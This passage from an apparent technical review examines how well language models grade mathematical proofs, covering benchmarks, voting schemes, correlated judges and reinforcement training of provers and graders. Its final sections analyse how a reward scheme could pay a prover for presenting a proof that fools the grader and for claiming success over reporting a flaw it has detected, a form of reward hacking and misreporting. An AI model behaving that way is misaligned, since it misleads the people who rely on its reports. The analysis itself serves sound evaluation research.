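Later that year, Dekoninck and colleagues got a much better result from newer models. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the expert 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote of five attempts, which is about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. The task was also easier, because the models only had to call each proof correct or incorrect, and the researchers had put more work into the instructions. GPT-4.1 was right only 61.4% of the time, which is worse than rejecting every proof, since experts had rejected 64% of them.

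About 84% of the problems in the corpus are at school level. In 2026, two benchmarks of university mathematics gave less encouraging results.

### Leniency in university mathematics

For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues had five models write proofs for 272 problems from ten subjects, mostly at the upper undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Seven models then graded the same proofs. Their leniency rates ranged from 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, which passed 90.2% of all proofs.

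A grader's overall pass rate can look about right even if many of its verdicts are wrong. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of proofs, the closest to the experts' figure, but it accepted 39.6% of the invalid proofs and rejected 12.3% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 proofs with the same share of invalid ones, it would wrongly accept 128 and wrongly reject 83, so the errors would largely cancel in the pass rate.

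Some of this leniency is toward minor errors. A proof needed 0.9 to pass, and the general scale gives 0.75 for a single small mistake that doesn't affect the rest of the argument, so a grader that forgave such a mistake would count as accepting an invalid proof. The experts' scores aren't perfect either. One expert commented that a solution was wrong because it claimed to construct something that a published result indicates is impossible, but still gave the proof 0.75.

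The graders' bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', on a scale of 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were 0.14 lower than the experts' and Grok 4's were 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that graders reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous and penalize proofs in complex analysis for omitting standard steps that experts don't require.

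A grader could also look lenient in combinatorics and strict in complex analysis simply because the proofs differed in quality, even if it treated both subjects the same way. A lenient grader can inflate scores only where there are weak proofs, and combinatorics had many. The experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. In complex analysis the strongest models got nearly everything right, so a grader could err on most of their proofs only by being too harsh.

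### Why a different marking scheme changed little

Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether stricter instructions would help. They prepared two marking schemes for each problem. The expert scheme allowed standard graduate-level theorems, while the course scheme penalized advanced results that the proof used without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert scheme and 0.67 under the course scheme, and its mean absolute error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions bring diminishing returns.

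Ma and colleagues found that a marking scheme greatly reduces a grader's errors, but they compared grading with a scheme to grading without one. The QEDBench graders always had a scheme and only its contents changed, so the two findings may be compatible.

The contents of the marking schemes often changed very little. One problem, for example, requires a path through a graph that visits a given series of large sets in order. Both schemes award full marks for defining the points that a path can reach at each stage, proving by induction that these always make up at least half the graph, and tracing a path backwards. The schemes differ mainly in details such as rounding and which advanced theorems a student may use.

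The experts had also graded with the expert scheme only. A model that followed the course scheme perfectly would have agreed less with their scores, so the experiment was unlikely to show an improvement. The graders did respond a little to the stricter scheme. GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency rate fell to 34.4%, and the share of valid proofs that DeepSeek-V3 rejected rose to 16.1%. QEDBench therefore gives no reason to grade without a problem-specific scheme.

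### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The second benchmark, VerifierBench, consists of the 888 proofs that experts annotated for AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026. The graders have to judge whether each proof is valid and explain any errors, without seeing a reference solution or a marking scheme.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count |
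|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |

For the last column, another model checked each grader's reported errors against the experts' notes. A rejection earned full credit if the grader found every error that mattered and reported no serious false ones. It earned 0.75 if the grader found the fatal error but missed lesser ones or added a few minor false ones, and 0.5 if the grader missed the fatal error or reported many false ones.

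The last column gives half credit even when a grader rejects a proof for the wrong reason, so it overstates the share of proofs rejected for the right reason. Dividing it by the previous column gives the average credit per correct rejection, about 0.75 for GPT-5.5 and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Up to half of GPT-5.5's correct rejections could therefore have had poor reasons, compared with at most 15% of Claude's. Claude rejected far too few proofs, but it usually had a good reason when it did reject one.

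Kong and colleagues chose proofs for VerifierBench that are harder to judge than ordinary ones. They had a smaller model grade each candidate proof several times and kept those to which it gave different verdicts. They also labelled a proof as correct only if it had no errors, so a grader could count as lenient for overlooking a minor error. The rates in the table are probably worse than the same models would achieve on a random sample of proofs.

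*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found that giving the right verdict is easier than locating the error. Experts checked 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. GPT-5 scored 89.7% when it judged whole solutions, but only 70.6% when it had to name the first incorrect step.

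The weakest graders in that test accepted almost everything. For Llama 3.3 70B, the two rates had an average of 57.0% and a harmonic mean, which penalizes imbalance, of 28.2%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the valid solutions but rejected only 16% of the invalid ones. The low rejection rate is partly due to a strict standard, since Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as invalid if any step was wrong or relied on an earlier mistake. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right when solving the problems, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

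The 20 models in the October 2026 study by Ospanov and colleagues also fell short of the two experts, whose scores had a correlation of 0.89 and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

### Missed gaps

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 VerifierBench proofs in which experts had marked an error. Most of these errors were gaps in the argument rather than false statements that the model could have checked one at a time. Kong and colleagues classify 51 as unjustified leaps, where the proof asserts something nontrivial without an adequate argument, and 14 as incomplete arguments, such as a missing case. Only 15 were calculation mistakes, and another 11 were wrong references to an earlier step or lemma, which don't make the mathematics false.

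One proof in the benchmark uses a familiar argument that, of all closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. It shows that a shortest curve would have to bend equally everywhere, and so be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the shortest. The experts called this a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number. If n is the largest, then n² can't be larger than n, so n must be 1. The proof about curves also contains a minor sign error in an earlier step, which a grader could easily report instead of the fatal one.

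A proof can also fail because it never uses a condition that the theorem needs. One QEDBench problem concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane without crossings. The dual has a point in every region of the original, including the outside, and for every edge of the original, it has an edge joining the points on either side. Experts gave all five models' proofs 0.5 because none assumed that the original graph was connected. Without that condition, the dual can have fewer regions than the original has points. Two separate triangles, for example, have six points, but their dual has only five regions. A Claude model gave one of these proofs 0.9 and called its construction mathematically sound.

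Mahdavi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about olympiad proofs. They found that models reliably flag incorrect solutions, even subtly incorrect ones, and err mainly in how much credit they give. The two findings are partly compatible, because a grader can notice an error and still accept the proof. When Gonzalez and colleagues let graders write an analysis as well as a score, the analyses often described serious flaws in proofs that the graders then passed. But this can't explain all the errors on VerifierBench, because Kong and colleagues counted a proof as rejected if the grader listed any substantive error.

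### Trust in presentation and in the question

Some graders seem to reward proofs for looking rigorous, and a proof full of formulas can look rigorous even when its logic is poor. Gonzalez and colleagues compared each proof's scores with its density of LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, but close to zero for GPT-5.2 Pro. If the correlation arose only because better proofs contain more formulas, GPT-5.2 Pro should have shown it too, since its scores were closest to the experts'. The effect is small, as a correlation of 0.169 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

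GPT-5.2 Pro had a different weakness. It gave credit to submissions that contained no relevant mathematics. When one solver failed to produce an answer, its submission consisted of the problem statement and an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro gave this 0.5 and explained that the credit was for "the correct problem context and formatting". It also gave 0.25 to a coherent proof of an unrelated theorem. The experts gave such submissions 0. Graders had to choose a score before explaining it, so these explanations may not show what led to the score.

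Graders also tended to treat the statement they were given as true. QEDBench mistakenly included an algebra problem whose statement was false. Some solvers based their proofs on the claim that the polynomials in x and y form a principal ideal domain, in which every ideal (a set closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial) consists of the multiples of a single element. This claim is false because the polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that contains both x and y. A single generator would have to divide both, so it would be a nonzero constant, and the ideal contains none. Nearly every grader gave these proofs 0.9, while the experts gave them 0.

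In another problem, one half of an "if and only if" statement was false. A solver pointed this out and gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample correct but gave the solution only 0.75, because the task was to prove the statement. The researchers had told the graders to use only the marking scheme, which may have contributed to the mistake if the scheme also assumed the statement was true. A human marker with the same scheme might also have hesitated, but would probably have asked someone about the problem.

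### Invented errors

Some graders report errors that don't exist. One VerifierBench proof concerned Borel sets, the sets of numbers that can be built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A model rejected the proof for starting from closed intervals, which include their endpoints, instead of open intervals, which don't. Both choices give the same sets. For example, the open interval from 0 to 1 is the union of the closed intervals from 1/n to 1 − 1/n for n = 3, 4, 5 and so on. In Kong and colleagues' error analysis, misunderstandings like this accounted for 5 of the 17 rejections of valid proofs by Intern-S2-Preview, a small open model.

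Invented errors accounted for none of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected. But that count excludes errors that a grader invents in proofs that really are invalid. The verdict is right in those cases, so only checking the grader's stated reasons can reveal the invented errors. An author who used the grader's report to repair the proof would work on the wrong step.

### Harshness towards terse or unusual proofs

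A grader can also describe a proof accurately but still judge it too severely. Kong and colleagues put 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrong rejections in this category. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as serious errors. In one of their examples, a grader rejected a valid stability argument for using a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

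The graders were harshest on doctoral-exam problems. On 91 proofs for 31 of these problems, GPT-5.5 accepted only 53.3% of the valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.5%. GPT-5.5 was also the best of the 11 models at writing proofs for the same problems. In general, models that were better at writing proofs rejected more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accepted fewer valid ones (−0.49). These figures are rough because there were so few proofs, but they suggest that a strong prover can be a poor choice of grader when valid proofs are scarce and rejecting one would be a serious loss.

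Students' proofs raise the same problem, since courses have their own conventions about what a proof can leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini gave the same grade as the graduate teaching assistants on every answer to the first part of the question, but on only 33% of answers to the last part. The graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 93% of answers to that part. The later parts depended on the earlier ones, so graders had to decide how much to penalize a mistake carried forward. The model also sometimes marked students down for using a different approach from the instructor's. Nader and colleagues found that their model grader disagreed with people particularly often about proofs that were wordy or nearly complete.

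### Do models prefer their own proofs?

A model that favours its own proofs would distort any comparison in which it both competes and grades. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation site, cites earlier research on this self-preference and other biases. For the 2026 USA olympiad, MathArena therefore used several models as a jury, and people then reviewed every solution.

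Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for graders in QEDBench to favor proofs from their own family of models. They estimated how much higher a grader scored those proofs, after adjusting for the experts' scores and the grader's general strictness. On a scale of 0 to 1, the difference was −0.014 for DeepSeek, −0.009 for GPT, −0.002 for Claude and +0.033 for Gemini.

For most families, however, the graders in this test scored proofs by a related model rather than their own. GPT-5.2 Pro graded proofs by GPT-5 Pro, for instance, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only Gemini 3 Pro was both a solver and a grader, and it had the only positive effect, 0.033. One model isn't enough to establish a pattern. The effect is also small compared with Llama 4 Maverick's average inflation of 0.106, though it could still change the order of two models with similar scores.

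Dekoninck and colleagues found a clearer problem when they measured accuracy instead of average scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each less accurate when grading their own proofs than when grading any other model's, and only Qwen3 was most accurate on its own. The difference was largest for o3, which graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and at least 84.8% of each other model's.

These results don't contradict QEDBench. A model that wrote a false step because it judged the step correct is likely to make the same judgment as a grader, even if it has no general preference for its own style. It may also score some proofs too high and others too low, which would barely change its average score. Using a different model as the grader avoids the most direct form of this problem, though two models can still miss the same errors.

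### What an acceptance is worth

If a share p of the submitted proofs are valid, then among the proofs that a grader accepts,

share valid = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. With GPT-5.5's rates on VerifierBench, 78.9% and 73.3%, this gives the following results for 1,000 proofs:

| Valid proofs submitted | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are valid |
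|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 395 | about 134 | 75% |
| 100 | about 79 | about 240 | 25% |

The grader is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it judges nine invalid proofs for every valid one. When it accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is valid rise by a factor of 0.789/0.267, or about 3. Even odds become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3.

Rejections, by contrast, become more reliable as valid proofs become rarer. When half the proofs are valid, about 78% of those the grader rejects are invalid, and when a tenth are valid, 97% are. A grader like this can therefore filter out most of the bad attempts at a hard problem, but it can't certify that the rest are valid.

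If only a tenth of submitted proofs are valid, a grader must accept valid proofs at 81 times the rate it accepts invalid ones for 90% of the proofs it accepts to be valid. A grader that accepted 78.9% of valid proofs would therefore have to accept just under 1% of invalid ones, compared with GPT-5.5's 26.7%. Real submissions may be easier to judge than the proofs in VerifierBench. But a strong model's failed attempts at a hard problem are often plausible arguments with one missing step, and graders accept this kind of invalid proof most easily.

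## Combining many checks of the same proof

Checking a proof many times, with one model or several, is a common way to make a grader's acceptance more trustworthy. A majority vote accepts the proof if more than half the checks do. Unanimous acceptance, which papers usually call pessimistic verification, rejects the proof if any check does. Averaging numerical scores requires a cutoff to turn the average into a verdict. Step-by-step checking examines each part of the proof separately. Tournaments compare proofs with each other, so they pick a winner without deciding whether it is valid.

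### What independent checks would achieve

Let t be the probability that one check accepts a valid proof, and f the probability that it accepts an invalid one. If the checks err independently, k checks all accept a valid proof with probability t^k and an invalid one with probability f^k. If a proof must pass every check, adding checks therefore lets through fewer invalid proofs but also fewer valid ones.

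On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 accepted valid proofs at a rate of t = 0.789 and invalid ones at a rate of f = 0.267. If eight checks were independent, all eight would accept 0.789⁸ ≈ 15% of valid proofs and 0.267⁸ ≈ 0.003% of invalid ones. A grader that required all eight to accept would therefore reject 85% of valid proofs, but over 99% of the proofs it accepted would be valid, even if only a tenth of the submitted proofs were.

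A majority vote would avoid that loss. With five independent checks, a majority would accept about 93% of valid proofs and 12% of invalid ones, so both error rates would be lower than for a single check. Both would approach zero as the number of checks grows, because t is above one half and f is below it.

### How shared blind spots set a floor

In practice, checks of the same proof are not independent. Some valid proofs are so clear that every check accepts them, and a model that misses an error once will often miss it again.

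Suppose that 60% of valid proofs are clear to every check, while each check accepts the other 40% with probability 0.4725. Suppose also that 10% of invalid proofs contain an error that every check misses, while each check accepts the other 90% with probability 0.1856. A single check then has the same rates as before, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4725 = 0.789 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1856 ≈ 0.267. But unanimous acceptance gives very different results:

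| Checks | Valid accepted, independent | Invalid accepted, independent | Valid accepted, two types | Invalid accepted, two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 7.1% | 68.9% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 0.5% | 62.0% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 0.003% | 60.1% | 10.0% |

The leniency rate can't fall below 10%, however many checks the grader runs. If 100 of 1,000 submitted proofs are valid, eight checks accept about 60 valid and 90 invalid proofs, so only 40% of the accepted proofs are valid, compared with 25% for a single check.

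*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a more general model in which each solution has its own probability q of passing a check. With enough votes, a majority accepts every solution whose q is above one half. Majority voting therefore makes an error that fools 70% of checks more likely to be accepted, with the probability rising to about 90% for a majority of nine. Requiring all nine checks to pass lowers it to 4%, but a valid proof with the same q would also be accepted only 4% of the time.

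Iyengar shows that when there are many candidate solutions, majority voting makes an accepted solution less trustworthy if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong solutions by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened with eight model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with final answers. Taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, instead of making one such call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut wrong acceptances by a quarter. The effect of voting therefore depends on the material, and neither test used proofs.

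### Unanimous acceptance in practice

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with unanimous acceptance on 300 expert-graded olympiad proofs. Adding votes hardly changed the performance of majority voting, while unanimous acceptance kept improving. They explain that a model often finds a subtle error on only a few of its attempts, so the proof still passes a majority vote but fails when acceptance must be unanimous.

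Repeating the same check of the whole proof wastes effort on errors that are easy to find. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested a progressive version, in which the model checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, this method lowered GPT-5-mini's leniency rate from about 34% to 18%, but the share of valid proofs it accepted also fell, from 92% to 85%.

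Some of those lost "valid" proofs may not have been valid. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but experts had labeled valid. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the experts had missed in nine of them and a minor error in another nine, and its objection was nonsense in only two. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The reviewers were judging their own method, but the difference between the models is large. Each extra check is another chance to report an error, and the errors a strong model reports are more likely to be real than those a weak model reports.

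Stopping early also saves money. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write, check and revise solutions to the six problems of IMO 2025, and marked the results themselves:

| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| 12 repeated checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive checks, up to four rounds | 22 | 985,000 |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and the count weights input tokens one sixth as much as output tokens. Six problems are too few to show how much better the progressive version is. But either kind of checking used far more tokens than writing the proofs, and DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further and checks each proof 64 times.

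### The AdvancedMathBench pipeline

Kong and colleagues trained an automatic grader to score the proofs that models write for AdvancedMathBench. They started from the small model Intern-S2-Preview and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The training data included about 2,000 expert annotations of model-written proofs.

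Most of the annotated proofs were invalid, so the model learned to reject proofs too often. To balance the data, Kong and colleagues gave the experts' suggested corrections to the models that had written the faulty proofs and asked them for repaired versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the repairs, and about 1,200 that passed became extra examples of valid proofs. The finished grader checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight.

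The table shows the effect of adding each component, measured on 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues kept out of the training data. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

| Grader | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Training that rewards correct verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Training that also rewards correct reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
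| Plus extra expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Plus repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Plus eight unanimous checks | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the repaired proofs, which added almost 13 points to the balanced score, while the eight checks added three. When all eight checks had to accept a proof, 79.4% of valid proofs and 15.0% of invalid ones passed. If the checks had been independent, only 19% of valid proofs and fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed, but the checks agreed closely with each other.

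The sample is small, so the eight-point gain in rejecting invalid proofs amounts to at most about seven proofs. The grader may also have trained on other proofs of the same problems, an advantage GPT-5.5 did not have, so the grader's lead could be smaller on new problems.

### Checking one step at a time

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-OSS-120B divide each proof into steps and judge each step separately, then accepted the proof only if every step passed. The share of valid proofs accepted fell from 78.5% to 36.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.1%. They conclude that checking whole proofs works better.

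Their figures also imply that the leniency rate fell from about 8% to 1%. Acceptance by the step-by-step grader was therefore about three times as strong an indication that a proof was valid. Someone who needs to trust the accepted proofs and can tolerate losing many good ones might reasonably prefer this grader.

This rule is most likely to reject a valid proof when the proof is long. If a grader wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps, independently for each step, a valid proof of 20 steps has a 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% chance of passing. Splitting a proof can also hide an error that no single step contains, such as a missing case, so the progressive method's initial check of the whole proof is useful.

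Another way to limit false alarms is to check the objections. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model looks for possible errors in pieces of the proof, and repeated votes decide whether each reported error is real. On a set of research-level proofs, increasing the votes from 10 to 30 per error raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 38.7% to 56.5% for one model and from 13.6% to 52.3% for another. These figures are for settings that rejected no valid proofs in the test set but might reject some elsewhere.

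### Averages and tournaments for choosing a proof

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that averaging more scores per proof improved the choice of the best of several attempts up to about 32 judgments per proof. The improvement then levelled off, presumably because the remaining errors were ones that the model made consistently.

Ma and colleagues found that averaging scores worked better than running tournaments, while Dekoninck and colleagues found the opposite for a tournament that compares every pair. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues later repeated the comparison with two models and two sets of problems, and neither method was consistently better. One set had only 29 problems, so a single different choice changed the result by more than three percentage points.

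Computation becomes a bigger concern as the number of proofs grows. With 256 attempts, comparing every pair takes 32,640 model calls, and judging each proof 32 times takes 8,192. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues instead used a knockout tournament to reduce the field to 16 proofs, then judged each of those 32 times, which takes about 750 calls in total. On the 2025 USA olympiad problem about a polynomial with a nonreal root, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did.

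In the same project, GPT-5 judged 48 flawed proofs for two hard olympiad problems and accepted seven. Neither taking a majority vote of five judgments nor giving GPT-5 a reference solution fixed this.

### One model or several

Using different models should reduce shared errors, but often by less than the number of models suggests. If k graders have equally variable errors and the average correlation between their errors is r, their average is about as informative as that of

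k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The correlation among the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared "errors"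 may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, and such ambiguity should be less common in proofs.

Asking the same model different questions can also expose different errors. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) noticed that small models often filled in a missing argument and then accepted the proof. One of their prompts uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if any repairs were needed. Others ask the model to check the conditions of every theorem, or to compare what the proof establishes with what the problem requires. Their final grader makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. It was more accurate than 12 calls with the best single prompt, and it raised the average of Qwen3.5-35B's true positive and true negative rates on ProofBench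 from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Adding another grader helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that averaging the scores of different models seldom beat the best single model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly why. It compares three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, each of which checked the same 300 proofs eight times. One is the general release, one was trained further on worked examples, and one was trained further with reinforcement learning on proofs.

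| Graders | Acceptances required | Invalid accepted | Valid rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Example-trained | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

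The example-trained version accepted eight invalid proofs, and the reinforcement-trained version rejected six of them. These two strict graders caught each other's errors even though they came from the same original model. Adding the more permissive general release did not help, because it removed only two more of the accepted proofs, and both were correct.

Rejecting 81% of valid proofs suits the system that Moshkov and colleagues built, though it would be a poor way to referee papers. The system writes proofs, checks them and revises the rejected ones, so a wrong rejection usually only delays it, while a wrong acceptance can end the search with an invalid proof. At IMO 2026 the system scored 30 out of 42, enough for gold, using about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 hours of processor time on writing and checking.

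The true leniency rate may be higher than 1.1%, because the correct labels came from a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 instead of people. An error that all three models missed would not appear in the table. Two proofs that the jury itself judged imperfect still passed all 24 checks. One had a minor fault, but the other relied on a false claim that columns could be rearranged, and a counterexample refuted its final answer. At the olympiad, both the system's own checks and the jury estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official markers gave. The whole excess came from problems 3 and 6, on which the submitted proofs had earned one point each.

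## Training models on the verdicts of a proof grader

If a grader accepts an invalid proof during training, the model may learn to write more proofs like it, whereas the same mistake in a contest loses the points for only one problem. Developers take this risk in training because experts can't mark proofs fast enough. Training *QED-Nano*, a small open model from 2026, required scores for 1,024 proofs in every batch.

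The usual method is reinforcement learning. A prover, the model that writes the proofs, makes several attempts at each problem, and a grader scores them. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Suppose four attempts score 6, 2, 0 and 0 out of 7. The average is 2, so training makes the first attempt more likely, the last two less likely, and does neither for the second. If the grader gave every attempt one more point, the effect of training would be the same. But if the proof that scored 6 is invalid but looks right, training reinforces whatever made it look right. Using a grader to choose the best of sixteen finished proofs, as Ma and colleagues did, can also favour an invalid proof that the grader scores highly, but it doesn't change the prover.

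### How DeepSeek trained its grader

Several later systems borrowed from DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in November 2025. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise solutions. Experts scored a sample of these as 1, 0.5 or 0. The grader sees the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, and must summarise any errors before giving its own score. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's reward is

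1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it answers in the required format. It earns 1 for matching the expert, 0.5 for being one level away, and 0 for calling a worthless proof perfect or a perfect one worthless.

This reward doesn't depend on which errors the grader reports. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because it omits a case. A grader that also gives 0 earns the full reward, whether it finds the missing case or overlooks it and marks a correct calculation as wrong. Training on scores alone can therefore produce a grader that often scores flawed proofs correctly but can't be trusted to identify their errors.

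Shao and colleagues dealt with this through meta-verification. Experts scored the quality of the grader's analyses, and a second model learned to predict those scores by checking whether the reported errors exist and justify the verdict. The grader's old reward was then multiplied by this quality score, so inventing an error could lose the grader its entire reward. Because the check starts from the errors the grader reports, it is better suited to catching invented errors than missed ones.

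The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the grader had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise may not reflect better analyses. Kong and colleagues tied this kind of reward more closely to human judgement by having their meta-verifier score each of the grader's analyses on how well it agreed with the experts' assessment of the same proof.

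### Rewarding a prover for judging its own work

The trained grader then supplied the reward for the prover. Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. For a response in the correct format,

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z.

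Here R_Y is s, the grader's score for the proof. The second part is R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × M, where s′ is now the score the prover gives its own proof and M is the meta-verification score for its self-analysis. The table assumes M = 1.

| Proof | Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
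| Worthless | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Worthless | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worthless, but fools the grader | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| Worthless, but fools the grader | 1 | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |

The second part of the formula rewards agreement with the grader, so it rewards honesty only when the grader is correct. When it is, a prover that can't solve the problem receives 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success. But if the grader accepts a worthless proof, the prover can receive the full reward for claiming success, provided its self-analysis also satisfies the meta-verifier. A prover that detects the flaw would lose 0.24 by reporting it.

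It also rewards a confident guess. Suppose a prover estimates that the grader will score its proof 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If M = 1, calling the proof perfect earns an average of 0.24p from the second part, and calling it worthless earns 0.24(1 − p). Calling it perfect earns more whenever p is above one half, so a self-awarded 1 may mean only that the prover estimated the chance of acceptance at more than one half.

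The prompt gives the prover the grading criteria and includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know", which is true only if the grader can detect the cheating.

### Automatic labels and 64 checks

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

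1. Run the grader on the proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a problem, run the meta-verifier several times and keep the report only if a majority confirms it.
3. If enough confirmed reports give the lowest score that any report gave, use that score as the label. If no report survives, label the proof 1. Otherwise, discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The argument for this is that checking an alleged error is easier than finding one. Even if the grader notices an error in only a few attempts, those attempts can determine the label, and by training on such labels the grader learns to find the error more often. But if it misses an error every time, the proof gets a 1, and the grader learns to accept more proofs like it. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks but give no figure.

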